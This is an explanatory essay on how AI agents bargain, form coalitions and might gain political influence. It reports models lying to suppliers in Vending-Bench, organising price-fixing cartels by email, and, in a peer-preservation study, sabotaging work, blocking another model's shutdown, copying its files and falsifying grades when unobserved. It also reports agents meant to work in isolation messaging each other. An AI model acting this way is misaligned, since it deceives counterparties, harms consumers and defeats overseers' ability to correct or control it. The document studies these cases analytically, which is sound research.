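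The two sides use different tests of honesty. Meta trained Cicero to send messages that matched the moves it was planning at that moment. A promise can pass this test even if Cicero changes its plan a minute later. Park and colleagues also require the speaker to keep the promise. They define deception by its effect, as the systematic creation of false beliefs for some purpose other than telling the truth, so they need not settle whether a program has intentions.

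The broken agreements with England and Russia could pass Meta's test but fail the second one. The North Sea promise is harder to defend, because Cicero had agreed on the attack before it made the promise. Cicero's controls probably missed this because they compared messages with planned moves for the current turn, and the promise was about what Cicero would do if somebody invaded later. The message about the girlfriend had nothing to do with moves, so a check against the plan could not catch it.

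Park and colleagues selected striking cases and did not estimate how common they were. In Meta's own test, 93% of messages matched Cicero's plan, which supports the word "largely". But that figure does not measure whether Cicero will keep its promise, which an ally needs to know before leaving a border undefended.

### Vague answers and invented quotes

Agents can also mislead without making a false promise. *Among Us* is a game in which a few hidden impostors try to kill the rest of a crew, who hold meetings and vote to eject suspects. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games between copies of Meta's Llama 3.2. Another model labelled 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation, meaning vague or evasive language, and 2.2% as false statements. For example, an impostor might admit it was near the scene but say it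 had not really seen what happened.

Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. Longer games could also produce this pattern, since they have more meetings and therefore more equivocation and more ejections. No type of deception reliably predicted who won. The experiment used only one model, much less capable than those of 2026. The labeling also probably missed some concealment, which made up just 0.7% of the labels, because it is hard to tell from an agent's statements that it has left out a fact.

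Newer models have told more direct lies when bargaining for profit. Vending-Bench, a test built by the company Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine business. The final bank balance is the only score, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that other distributors were offering chips for $0.50 to $0.80, and Inc. reports that Andon Labs found the model had invented these quotes. Claude World reports that the model also got a 40% price cut after falsely claiming to buy exclusively from one supplier. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a similar lie by Claude Fable 5 about a cheaper rival.

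These lies, like the bluffs Facebook's agents learned in 2017, carried no penalty unless the other side found out. A real supplier might ask to see the rival quote or talk to other suppliers.

One comparison suggests that a more honest agent may bargain worse. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.8 had largely dropped these deceptive tactics. But *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that its predecessor, Opus 4.7, talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.8 also sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. Honesty cannot explain those payments, since an honest agent can still distrust others. The two versions may also differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show how much honesty alone weakens an agent's bargaining.

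### How sellers' programs keep prices up

Agents that cooperate reliably with one another can harm everyone else. Economists have studied this possibility most closely in pricing, where sellers gain from keeping prices high but each is tempted to undercut the others. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, simulated a market for two similar products that each cost 1 to make. Their demand formula implies these profits per period:

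| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| A undercuts at 1.66, B stays at 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

At the competitive price, neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. The two sellers earn the most together when both charge the monopoly price. They face the same situation as the two councils, with T = 41.2, R = 33.7 and P = 22.3, so high prices can last if d is at least about 0.4. A seller that adjusts its prices every day would easily meet that condition, because tomorrow's profit is worth almost as much as today's.

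Programs can reach such prices without instructions to cooperate. Fish and colleagues credit Emilio Calvano and colleagues with showing this in 2020, using a method called Q-learning. A Q-learning program estimates the long-term profit from each price and updates its estimates after every period. After training, pairs of these programs held prices above the competitive level. When one program cut its price, the other did too, and the cuts faded over several periods. But the training was slow and costly, and competitors could easily exploit the trained programs, so many people doubted that companies would use them.

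Language models need no such training period. Fish and colleagues let pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw its own sales and profits and both sellers' recent prices, and wrote itself notes for the next period. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-term profit, without mentioning cooperation or revealing that its rival was a program. The agents could not exchange messages.

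The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and a small change in the wording of their instructions had a large effect on those prices. One version repeated that profit was important, while the other pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Over 21 runs of each, the profit version led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues report similar results with OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.2.

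Fear of a price war partly explains the high prices. When the researchers returned to early points in their simulations and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned a price war, so this explicit fear cannot be the whole explanation. The agents also tended to follow a rival's price cuts and increases, much like the Q-learning programs.

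Agents can also avoid competing by specialising. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that when models chose how much of several goods to sell, they divided the markets among themselves.

Bichler and colleagues had two sellers offer identical products, so the cheaper one took the whole market, which made high prices harder to sustain. They first paired seven conventional learning programs in every combination, including each with itself. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings were near the competitive price, and two of the three exceptions involved the same program. Language models could keep prices high when they chose a price every period after seeing the full list of recent prices. Models that saw only a summary, and assigned probabilities to a range of prices once every 25 periods, moved towards the competitive price when they faced one another.

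These set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate one cause. It does show that someone who inspects only the model and its instructions could miss what keeps prices up. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

### Cartels by email

The agents in those pricing experiments could communicate only through prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, where several models run vending machines at the same location, the models can also email each other. Claude Opus 4.6 used email to organise what it called a price cartel. Claude World reports that the three rival models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, all joined. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3, which Opus 4.6 celebrated as a success.

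In Andon Labs' internal business simulations, two later models formed price-fixing cartels, Fable 5 in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so it could dictate the competitor's prices.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed in the arena. They knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which ones. According to Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, all three were buying drinks for $1.50 when Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

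The patience condition helps explain the temptation to undercut. If customers always chose the cheapest drink, three sellers charging $2.15 would each earn about 22 cents per customer in the market. A seller charging $2.14 would win every customer and earn 64 cents from each. If undercutting started a price war that wiped out all later profit, the agreement would hold only if d were at least 0.66. Over a year of daily sales, d should be well above that, so the sellers could have kept the agreement if each had expected the others to punish a breach for long enough. Sol may have expected only weak punishment, or considered only the next few sales.

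Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. These counts do not show which model was most likely to break a truce, because they do not include how many truces each one made. Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against it, but later proposed similar arrangements.

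Nothing in these results suggests that AI systems are loyal to one another. The models joined cartels when high prices were profitable and left when undercutting was more profitable, as human sellers often do.

### Protecting other models

Some models have protected another model when they had nothing obvious to gain. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), a study led by Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. According to the news site DIGIT, the test was set in a fictional company, where one agent either assessed another agent's performance or managed the server that stored the other agent. The assessing agent could infer from the documents it received that its actions might lead to the other model's removal.

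The agents were told about their past dealings with each other, but nobody told them to protect each other. All eight models still did so in some runs, by introducing errors into their work, changing settings to prevent a shutdown, or copying the other model's files to another server. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some graded honestly when they thought people were watching and falsified the scores when they thought nobody was. The highest rate of protective behaviour in the study was 99%. The behaviour was stronger towards partners that had cooperated, but it also occurred with those that had not.

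The protected model made no request or promise, so this is not a coalition in the usual sense. A Duke University blog post, *I'm sorry HAL, I can't say that* (2026), gives two possible causes. The models may have absorbed ideas about loyalty from human writing, or their trained reluctance to cause harm may extend to deleting a useful program. Neither explanation requires a model to see other AI systems as its own side.

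Models have also coordinated in settings that were not designed to study cooperation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged messages and acted together.

### Agreement, learning or similarity?

Agents can act together for at least three reasons. People may design them to do so, as Kramár and colleagues did when they gave agents a procedure for signing contracts. The agents may learn or work out for themselves that coordination benefits them, as Calvano's pricing programs did. Or they may respond alike because they were trained in similar ways, without adjusting to one another.

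Similar programs can easily appear to conspire when they are not, as a conventional program called UCB showed in Bichler and colleagues' tests. UCB favours prices that have been profitable or that it has seldom tried. It learns only from its own profits and has no model of how a rival will respond to its prices. When two copies competed, the market price ended 93% of the way from cost to the highest price allowed. When UCB competed against a different learning program, the price ended only 25% of the way up. The two copies probably changed their prices in step, so neither learned how much it could gain by undercutting the other.

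Researchers can separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time:

- **Remove the arrangement.** If people designed the cooperation, it should stop or weaken when they delete the instruction or close the channel that supports it. Sol's proposal to its competitors would have been impossible without email.
- **Force a breach.** A researcher makes one seller cut its price for a single period. If the others cut theirs in response and later raise them again, they are adjusting to one another. This is stronger evidence than noticing that prices rise and fall together, which a change in demand could also cause.
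- **Replace the partner with a recording.** If an agent behaves the same way towards a partner that cannot respond, its behaviour may be a habit. If high prices disappear once the agent learns that nobody can retaliate, fear of retaliation was probably supporting them.
- **Mix the models.** Cooperation that occurs only between copies suggests similar training. Cooperation between models from different companies is weaker evidence against that explanation, because developers train on much of the same public text.

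The most useful test of why some models protected one another would vary what is being deleted. The assessing agent could face the deletion of another AI model, an ordinary database or a human colleague's archive, each with the same record of past help. Protecting all three equally would more likely reflect a general reluctance to destroy useful things, while protecting only the model would be much better evidence that AI agents favour their own kind.

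## How could skill at bargaining become political influence?

An agent that wins a board game or a test negotiation has no power over a parliament. Its skill becomes political influence only if four things are true:

1. Agents become good at finding deals and assembling majorities for them.
2. Collective decisions reward whoever assembles the majority.
3. Agents gain access to those decisions.
4. People adopt what the agents propose.

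The argument fails if any of these four fails. If each had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all four holding would be only about 24%. The argument does not require agents to have political aims of their own, because an agent that faithfully serves a party or a company can also change what a parliament decides.

### Can agents assemble a majority?

Agents bargain well with one other party over a price, but there is weaker evidence that they bargain well in groups. The failed votes in Ali's experiments showed that models often miss a plan that every group would accept. In the GPT-4.1 games with conflicting interests and a unanimity rule, the two representatives who were not proposing made 24 counteroffers, and none suggested the one plan that helped everyone. In all 60 of the later games with Qwen3-Next-80B, the proposer could have offered a shared gain without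 any calculation by calling a vote on the request of the group that stood to lose.

A simple aid removed much of this weakness. Ali replayed 36 conversations and gave some proposers a count of the groups each plan would benefit, a reminder of the votes needed, and an instruction to assume that representatives would vote for whatever benefited their own group. These proposers were 32 percentage points more likely to choose the plan that was best for their own group among those that could pass. In the 12 conversations with conflicting interests and a unanimity rule, compromise proposals rose from one to nine, though nobody voted on them. An ordinary program can count likely votes, so a party could probably build a system that works much better than a model alone.

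Nobody in politics has a table showing how much each side values each outcome. A party leader may not know how much she would give up for a ministry until somebody offers her one. AI agents should therefore do better where positions are public than in private coalition talks. Positions are public, for example, when legislators negotiate over a long list of amendments and have already voted on similar ones.

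### What is a pivotal vote worth?

Suppose a parliament has parties with 49, 48 and 3 seats, and a majority requires 51. Any two parties can govern together, as in the earlier division of 100 among A, B and C. In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed using the Shapley value to measure power in such a body. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the party whose arrival completes a majority is pivotal. A party's Shapley–Shubik power index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. Here each party's index is one third, despite the difference in seats.

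A tiny change in seats can change these figures completely.

| Seats | Largest party's power | Second party's power | Smallest party's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 48, 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 50, 47, 3 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 51, 46, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If one member crosses from the second-largest party to the largest, the largest party's power doubles, but if the same member joins the smallest party instead, nobody's power changes. A negotiator who knows this can save her best offer for a defection that would shift power.

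The same is true of votes on a single bill. Suppose that 48 of 101 members support a bill, 47 oppose it and 6 are undecided, so the sponsor needs three more votes. A sponsor who picked three of the 53 unconvinced members at random would have a 31% chance of reaching at least one undecided member, and a chance below one in a thousand that all three were undecided. Party whips keep lists of doubtful members, so an agent would help a party leader much less than it would help an outsider without such a list. It might also help a whip when hundreds of amendments come up in a single week.

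The index leaves out which parties are willing to work together. If the two large parties refuse to govern with each other, every possible majority includes the party with 3 seats, which can then demand far more than a third. An agent that knows only the seat counts would miss this.

### What is the right to propose worth?

In 1989 David Baron and John Ferejohn published what became a standard model of bargaining in legislatures, in which members have a sum of money to divide. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes a division, and everyone votes on it without amendments. If the proposal fails, a new round begins, and fully patient members lose nothing by waiting.

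Suppose there are n equal members. If a proposal fails, they are back where they started, and each can expect an average share of 1/n. A member will therefore vote for any proposal that gives at least 1/n. If q votes are enough, the proposer votes for the plan, buys q − 1 other votes at this price and keeps

1 − (q − 1)/n

| Members | Votes needed | Proposer keeps | Each partner gets | Members with nothing |
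|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 1 |
| 101 | 51 | 50.5% | 1.0% | 50 |
| 101 | 68 | 33.7% | 1.0% | 33 |
| 101 | 101 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0 |

With three members and majority rule, the proposer gets twice as much money as her partner, although their votes count equally. With 101 members, she gets about half of the money and 51 times as much as each partner. The difference comes entirely from agenda power. It disappears under a unanimity rule, because the proposer then has to pay everyone.

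The model also suggests how whoever drafts the proposal could gain influence without harming the proposer. In the three-member case, member A keeps two thirds of the money whether she gives the remaining third to B or to C. If she lets an agent write the proposal, she has little reason to check its choice of partner, even though that choice decides whether B or C gets the third. With 101 members, the drafter chooses 50 partners from 100. A slight bias in a drafting system could therefore decide who is left out, even if the system serves the proposer faithfully.

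Real proposers usually take less than the model predicts, partly because it can be hard to work out which partner would accept the least. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* describes a case in which that partner is the member who would get the most if every proposal failed. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are dividing 100 by majority vote. Alice proposes first and Bob second, and if both proposals fail, Alice gets 20, Bob 30 and Carol 50. In the second round, Bob would win Alice's vote by offering her 20, keep 80 and leave Carol with nothing. Carol should therefore accept almost any offer from Alice in the first round, while Bob would hold out for 80.

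A proposer who is unsure of this reasoning, or doubts that Carol will follow it, may offer a more equal split to be safe. An agent that works through the rounds correctly could advise Alice to offer Carol very little. The agent's skill at calculation would then earn Alice more money, unless Carol voted no out of anger. Researchers would have to test this with people, because Ali's voters were all language models and approved every plan that helped their own group.

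### Staff work for legislators and diplomats

AI agents can do staff work without new legal powers. A legislator can ask one to count votes, compare texts or draft a compromise, then present the result as her own. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri that he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. The chatbots made no decisions themselves, but nobody outside his office can tell whether their answers changed one.

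How much influence AI agents gain through staff work depends on how carefully people edit their drafts. In the simulated Flemish coalition talks, about a fifth of the final clauses did not come from any party's manifesto or opening position. Tired negotiators who approved such a draft would be adopting ideas that none of them had proposed. But real coalition talks include policy specialists, who would probably remove many of these clauses.

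Diplomats may have even more use for agents because treaties cover so many issues. Ten issues with two options each allow 1,024 packages, far more than a delegation can discuss. Many treaty talks also work by consensus, which removes the advantage that the proposer has in the Baron–Ferejohn model. Under consensus, an agent would help mainly by finding trades that everyone prefers to no treaty. Diplomats would still need their government's approval, and might refuse to enter their country's secret negotiating limits into a company's system.

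### Lobbying at low cost

A lobbying group often needs allies before it can approach a legislator. Talking to 3,000 local associations for 20 minutes each would take a staff member 1,000 hours. If 2% of them agreed to sign a joint letter, the group would gain 60 allies. An agent could contact the same associations for about three dollars, based on the cost per conversation in the MIT competition. A stronger model and human supervision would cost more, but still far less than the staff time.

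Signatures also become less persuasive when they are easy to collect. A legislator who receives a letter from 60 associations may take it as a sign that many people care about the issue, partly because getting that many associations to sign used to take so much work. Once she knows that agents can collect signatures with almost no effort, she has reason to discount them. She may then give more weight to what agents cannot easily produce, such as a room full of constituents.

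The documented uses so far target voters more than legislators. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. The AI chooses what to write in these conversations, but voters still decide how to vote. One of the reports is a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, written by the vendor Convos. A vendor's own account is weak evidence that its product changed the result.

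### Agents that vote for other people

Some online organisations have given AI agents votes. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, members use digital tokens to vote on matters such as spending from a common treasury. Members can usually delegate their votes.

Low turnout gives reliable voters unusual power in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). According to research collected in *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), participation averages 6.3%, and the top tenth of voters control 76.2% of the voting power. In an analysis of more than 370 proposals in two large DAOs, Compound and Uniswap, as few as three to five voters could decide most votes. No current DAO limits the share of votes that AI agents may hold.

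Arbitrum, a DAO that governs a blockchain network, is the clearest case. In September 2024 its members lent 7 million voting tokens for one year to a pool run by a group called Event Horizon. The pool was meant to give voting power to people who could not afford many tokens, but it attracted few of them. *Event Horizon Updates* reported an average of 15.2 voters over five proposals, up from about 7 before the loan. If those voters shared the 7 million tokens equally, each controlled about 460,000.

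Event Horizon then moved towards AI agents. It describes each human voter in the new model as an "emperor" who gives an AI "consul" general instructions. The consul votes accordingly until it receives new instructions, and reports back. In *The mission*, Event Horizon asked whether people would prefer 10 humans voting manually or 10,000 agents that match their principals' preferences 90% of the time.

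Whether AI agents represent a group's members depends on what kind of mistakes the agents make. Suppose each of 10,000 members has an agent that votes for them, and 52% of the members favour a proposal. If each agent has an independent 10% chance of voting the wrong way, the errors largely cancel out. About 51.6% of the agents vote yes, and the proposal almost always passes. By comparison, a vote among ten members chosen at random would produce a yes majority only about 43% of the time. But if the agents share a bias and every error turns a yes into a no, support falls to 42% and the proposal fails. Agents built on the same model could well share such a bias, so 90% accuracy isn't enough to show that they represent the members.

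L2BEAT, a research firm that votes in Arbitrum, objected that members had never approved the change. In 2025, L2BEAT's *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* let them choose whether to leave the pool at 7 million tokens, cut it to 100,000 or end it. The pool was then Arbitrum's 19th largest delegate. L2BEAT judged that 100,000 tokens would keep the experiment going without letting the pool change the result of a vote.

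Several members supported the cut. One objected that nobody clearly understood how the agents decided or where to find their voting record, but also wrote that the pool had done no harm in nearly a year. Another member wanted to keep all 7 million tokens in use because the organisation was struggling to reach its quorum, the minimum turnout for a valid vote. So an institution can come to depend on an agent's votes even if its members have doubts about how the agent uses them.

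An AI agent can hold votes without having influence. *DAO-AI* (2025) compared an AI agent's votes with those of people in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) and found an agreement rate of 0.93 for the agent and 0.77 for the average human voter. This makes the agent a plausible substitute for an average voter, but an agent that votes with the majority anyway does not change the outcome. To measure influence, researchers would have to recount past votes without the agents and see how many results change.

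DAOs are also easier to enter than parliaments. Anyone can buy tokens or receive them by delegation, and software can cast the votes. Voters elect members of parliament by name, and generally only those members can vote there, so an agent can advise them but cannot take a seat.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania seemed to give an AI system political office in September 2025. According to Reuters (2025), Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the system, Diella, as a member of his cabinet that would manage and award all public tenders, and said it would help free them of corruption. Diella had started as a chatbot on the government's online services portal.

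A year later, Diella's role was much smaller than the title "minister" suggested. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that Diella had no ministry, staff or budget of its own. Reida Kashta, the head of the Public Procurement Agency, told the investigative network BIRN that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications. BIRN concluded that Diella's part in tenders remained unclear. The report identifies no contract that Diella had awarded.

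The Constitutional Court then limited what the title could mean. On 8 October 2026 it rejected a challenge by 39 opposition lawmakers to the decrees behind the appointment, holding that it could not review them in the way the lawmakers had asked. The decrees therefore remain in force. But *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (Albanian Daily News, 2026) reports that the court also stressed that using AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers.

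Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that Albania's Constitutional Court described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. The court found that the decrees had not made Diella a member of the Council of Ministers. When an institution acts through AI, the body or official that holds the legal power remains responsible.

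The government's plans could still give the system agenda power. In a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë*, Rama said that work on a new procurement system was about to begin. Diella would open a virtual file on each company, using data from more than 40 public registers. It would also oversee technical specifications, price limit calculations and bid evaluation. The agency adds that people will still make the decisions. But a specification can rule out most bidders before anyone compares prices, so the software may leave only one company for the official who signs the final award.

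Whoever controls the software would share that power, and the people who configure it can take bribes. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella for this.

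### Do people adopt what AI proposes?

The best evidence that people might accept an agent's proposals comes from research on persuasion. A study by Hackenburg and colleagues at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, first published in June 2026, reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 targets of persuasion.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to chat with an AI model, a human persuader or, as a control, a model that discussed something unrelated to politics. They did not tell participants whether their partner was human. Conversations on policy typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants then rated their agreement again.

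The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
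| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters were coached by practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but the AI kept its lead. The unconstrained models wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

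The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much information it delivered. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the slowed version made about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

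Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed participants from the three policy experiments, typically ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

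These results are strong evidence that AI can change individual opinions in text, but brokering a coalition is a different task. Each participant in the study could change her mind without waiting for anyone else, and she gave up nothing by doing so. In the parliament with 49, 48 and 3 seats, winning over the smallest party achieves nothing unless a large party also agrees, and the terms that attract one may drive away the other. A party leader can also accept every argument for a policy and still demand a ministry in return for her vote, and more facts would not meet that demand.

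Politicians also differ from paid survey participants. They know their subject, and the AI's lead was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0). The participants were talking to strangers, whereas party leaders have often dealt with one another for years. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. In Diplomacy, where the listeners had their own interests and knew a machine was present, Cicero's persuasion attempts succeeded half as often as people's did, though Cicero is a much older system.

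Persuasion could still help a broker indirectly, because some parties ask their members to approve a coalition agreement. Among study participants who had opposed the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people. Even a much smaller effect could decide a close ballot held the next day. The resulting government would have to last for years, though its supporters' enthusiasm might fade within months.

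### What stands between an agent and a decision

Formal authority protects an institution only if the people who hold it use it. A minister can reject an agent's draft, but to do so sensibly she has to know what else was possible. The data analysts in Anthropic's experiment usually chose the method their agent argued for, but they had no opponents present. A parliamentary committee has opposing sides, and the side that loses from a draft has a strong reason to look for alternatives.

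Personal trust is harder for an agent to acquire. If one party leader asks another to vote for an unpopular budget now in exchange for help next year, the second leader judges the promise by their years of dealings with each other. An agent can draft the deal but cannot provide that history. Its influence would probably be greatest on deals that take effect at once, such as trading support for two amendments in the same vote.

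Secrecy limits what agents know. Negotiators often reveal the most they would concede only in person, because they could lose their position in the party if it leaked. An agent without this information has to infer it from public statements, which parties write partly to mislead their rivals. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from seeing how much of a deal an agent designed.

Veto points, where somebody can stop a decision, weaken a good broker in two ways. Each one adds a party that the deal has to satisfy, which reduces the proposer's share (see the unanimity row in the Baron–Ferejohn table), and each adds a chance of failure. If a bill has an independent 80% chance of getting through each of two chambers, a court and a referendum, it has a 41% chance of getting through all four.

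Rival agents can cancel out part of one another's influence. Suppose a better agent helps one of three legislators win the right to propose more often. If all three get equally good agents, each returns to an average share of one third, minus the cost of the agent. Gains from trades across issues do not cancel this way, because both parties and their voters can benefit.

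## Who would gain power if agents negotiate in politics?

If all legislators had equally good agents, the balance of power between them would stay roughly the same. But agents may let people who previously could not bargain do so, some people will have better agents than others, and officials may use agents to replace staff whose cooperation they now need. Forecasts therefore disagree about whether ordinary citizens, the owners of the best agents, officials or the AI systems themselves would gain power. These forecasts all extend economic or political theory to agents that hardly anyone has yet used in politics.

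Suppose a town council has to decide whether to rezone a site to allow a new building. The developer would earn 6 million. Each of the 5,000 residents nearby would lose 2,000 in light, quiet and property value, for a total of 10 million. The building would do more harm than good, but the developer could easily win.

### Why large groups struggle to organise

The economist Mancur Olson explained the residents' weakness in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If the plan fails, every resident benefits, including those who did nothing to stop it. Suppose a resident values the time and effort of going to a hearing at 60, and her going lowers the chance of approval by a tenth of a percentage point. That reduction is worth only 2 to her, so she and the other residents stay at home. The developer keeps the whole gain from its own effort. A lawyer who costs 100,000 and raises the chance of approval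 by 10 points is worth 600,000 to it.

Small groups have less trouble funding a shared effort because one member may have enough at stake to pay for everyone. If approval would cost a hotel owner 2 million, a lawyer who lowered the chance of approval by 10 percentage points would be worth 200,000 to her, and she would hire one for less than that even if nobody else paid. Olson argued that large groups usually need compulsion or a private reward, such as insurance open only to members, to get people to contribute.

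An AI agent that files an objection for 10 cents changes the resident's first calculation, since 10 cents is less than $2, but she may still be tempted to let others pay for the lawyer. If all 5,000 residents shared the cost, she would pay $20 for help worth $200 to her, but her $20 hardly affects whether the group can hire anyone. Agents could collect conditional pledges, as in the water-plant example, so that nobody pays unless 4,000 residents promise $25 each. No one would risk money on a failed campaign, but each resident may still hope to be one of the 1,000 who pay nothing.

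### Coase's argument and its limits

Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that agents could put into practice an idea from Ronald Coase's 1960 article *The Problem of Social Cost*. Coase considered what would happen if people could bargain at no cost over the harm they do one another. Suppose a building would earn a developer 6 million but cost 5,000 residents 2,000 each, or 10 million in total. If the residents have a legal right to refuse the building, the developer can't offer them enough to give it up. If the developer has the right to build, the residents can each contribute 1,600 and offer it 8 million not to, which is more than it would earn from building. The site stays empty in both cases, but the law determines whether the residents have to pay for that.

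Unequal wealth undermines this result. Suppose the residents are poor and can raise at most 1,000 each. They can still block the building if they have the right to refuse it. But if the developer has the right to build, their combined 5 million cannot match its profit of 6 million, and the building goes up. Krier accepts that wealth affects what people can bid, and that people often demand more to give up a right than they would pay to get it. He therefore treats who starts with which rights as a constitutional choice for democratic politics, but that is where the developer and the residents were already fighting.

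Unclear rights cause another problem. In many zoning disputes, the council may say yes or no, the losing side may appeal, and a court may overturn the result. The parties therefore bargain over their chances in court, which favours whoever can afford the longest case. Deals with a government are even less secure, because a later council could rezone a site that residents had paid to keep empty. Krier calls this the "political Coase theorem" problem, in which no higher authority can enforce a ruler's promises. He takes the term from the economist Daron Acemoglu.

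Some critics object to treating harm as something to buy and sell at all. In *The Chicago School's Coasean Incoherence*, Condon recounts Alyssa Battistoni's argument that Coase's approach leaves domination out of the account of harm. A resident paid 2,000 for her lost sunlight might still object that a stranger could take it without asking.

### Could agents spread power?

Citizens might gain power because agents could make bargaining cheaper. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues note in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents might learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance very cheaply. People would then attempt deals that are not worth the trouble today. Krier imagines that everyone has a personal agent that knows their preferences in detail. When a factory proposes to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name a joint price.

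Large groups also face holdouts. Suppose the building is worth 14 million to the developer, enough to compensate every resident and still profit. If all 5,000 residents must agree, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance of a deal is below 1%. Krier suggests that residents form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the least they would accept, and software turns the answers into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same amount. He argues that residents then do best by answering honestly, because asking for too much risks the deal without raising their own payment.

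The rule for setting the common payment matters more than this suggests. Suppose 4,999 residents would accept 2,000 each and one needs 3,000. If the payment has to satisfy everyone, the developer must pay each resident 3,000, a total of 15 million, and the deal fails. If the payment is the average of their answers, the deal succeeds but leaves that resident almost 1,000 worse off. Software can add up the answers instantly, but someone still has to decide whether a minority can block a deal the majority would accept.

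Krier also proposes that anyone who claims a large loss regularly pay a percentage of the claim. This would discourage bluffing, but sincere people would have to pay too. At 1% a year, someone who truly values her view at 50,000 would pay 500 a year for claiming that amount. Krier also wants coalitions that block a project to compensate the people who lose out as a result, such as future tenants who would have paid lower rents. Residents can be a powerful minority too, and giving them more bargaining power could mean fewer homes for people who do not yet live in the town.

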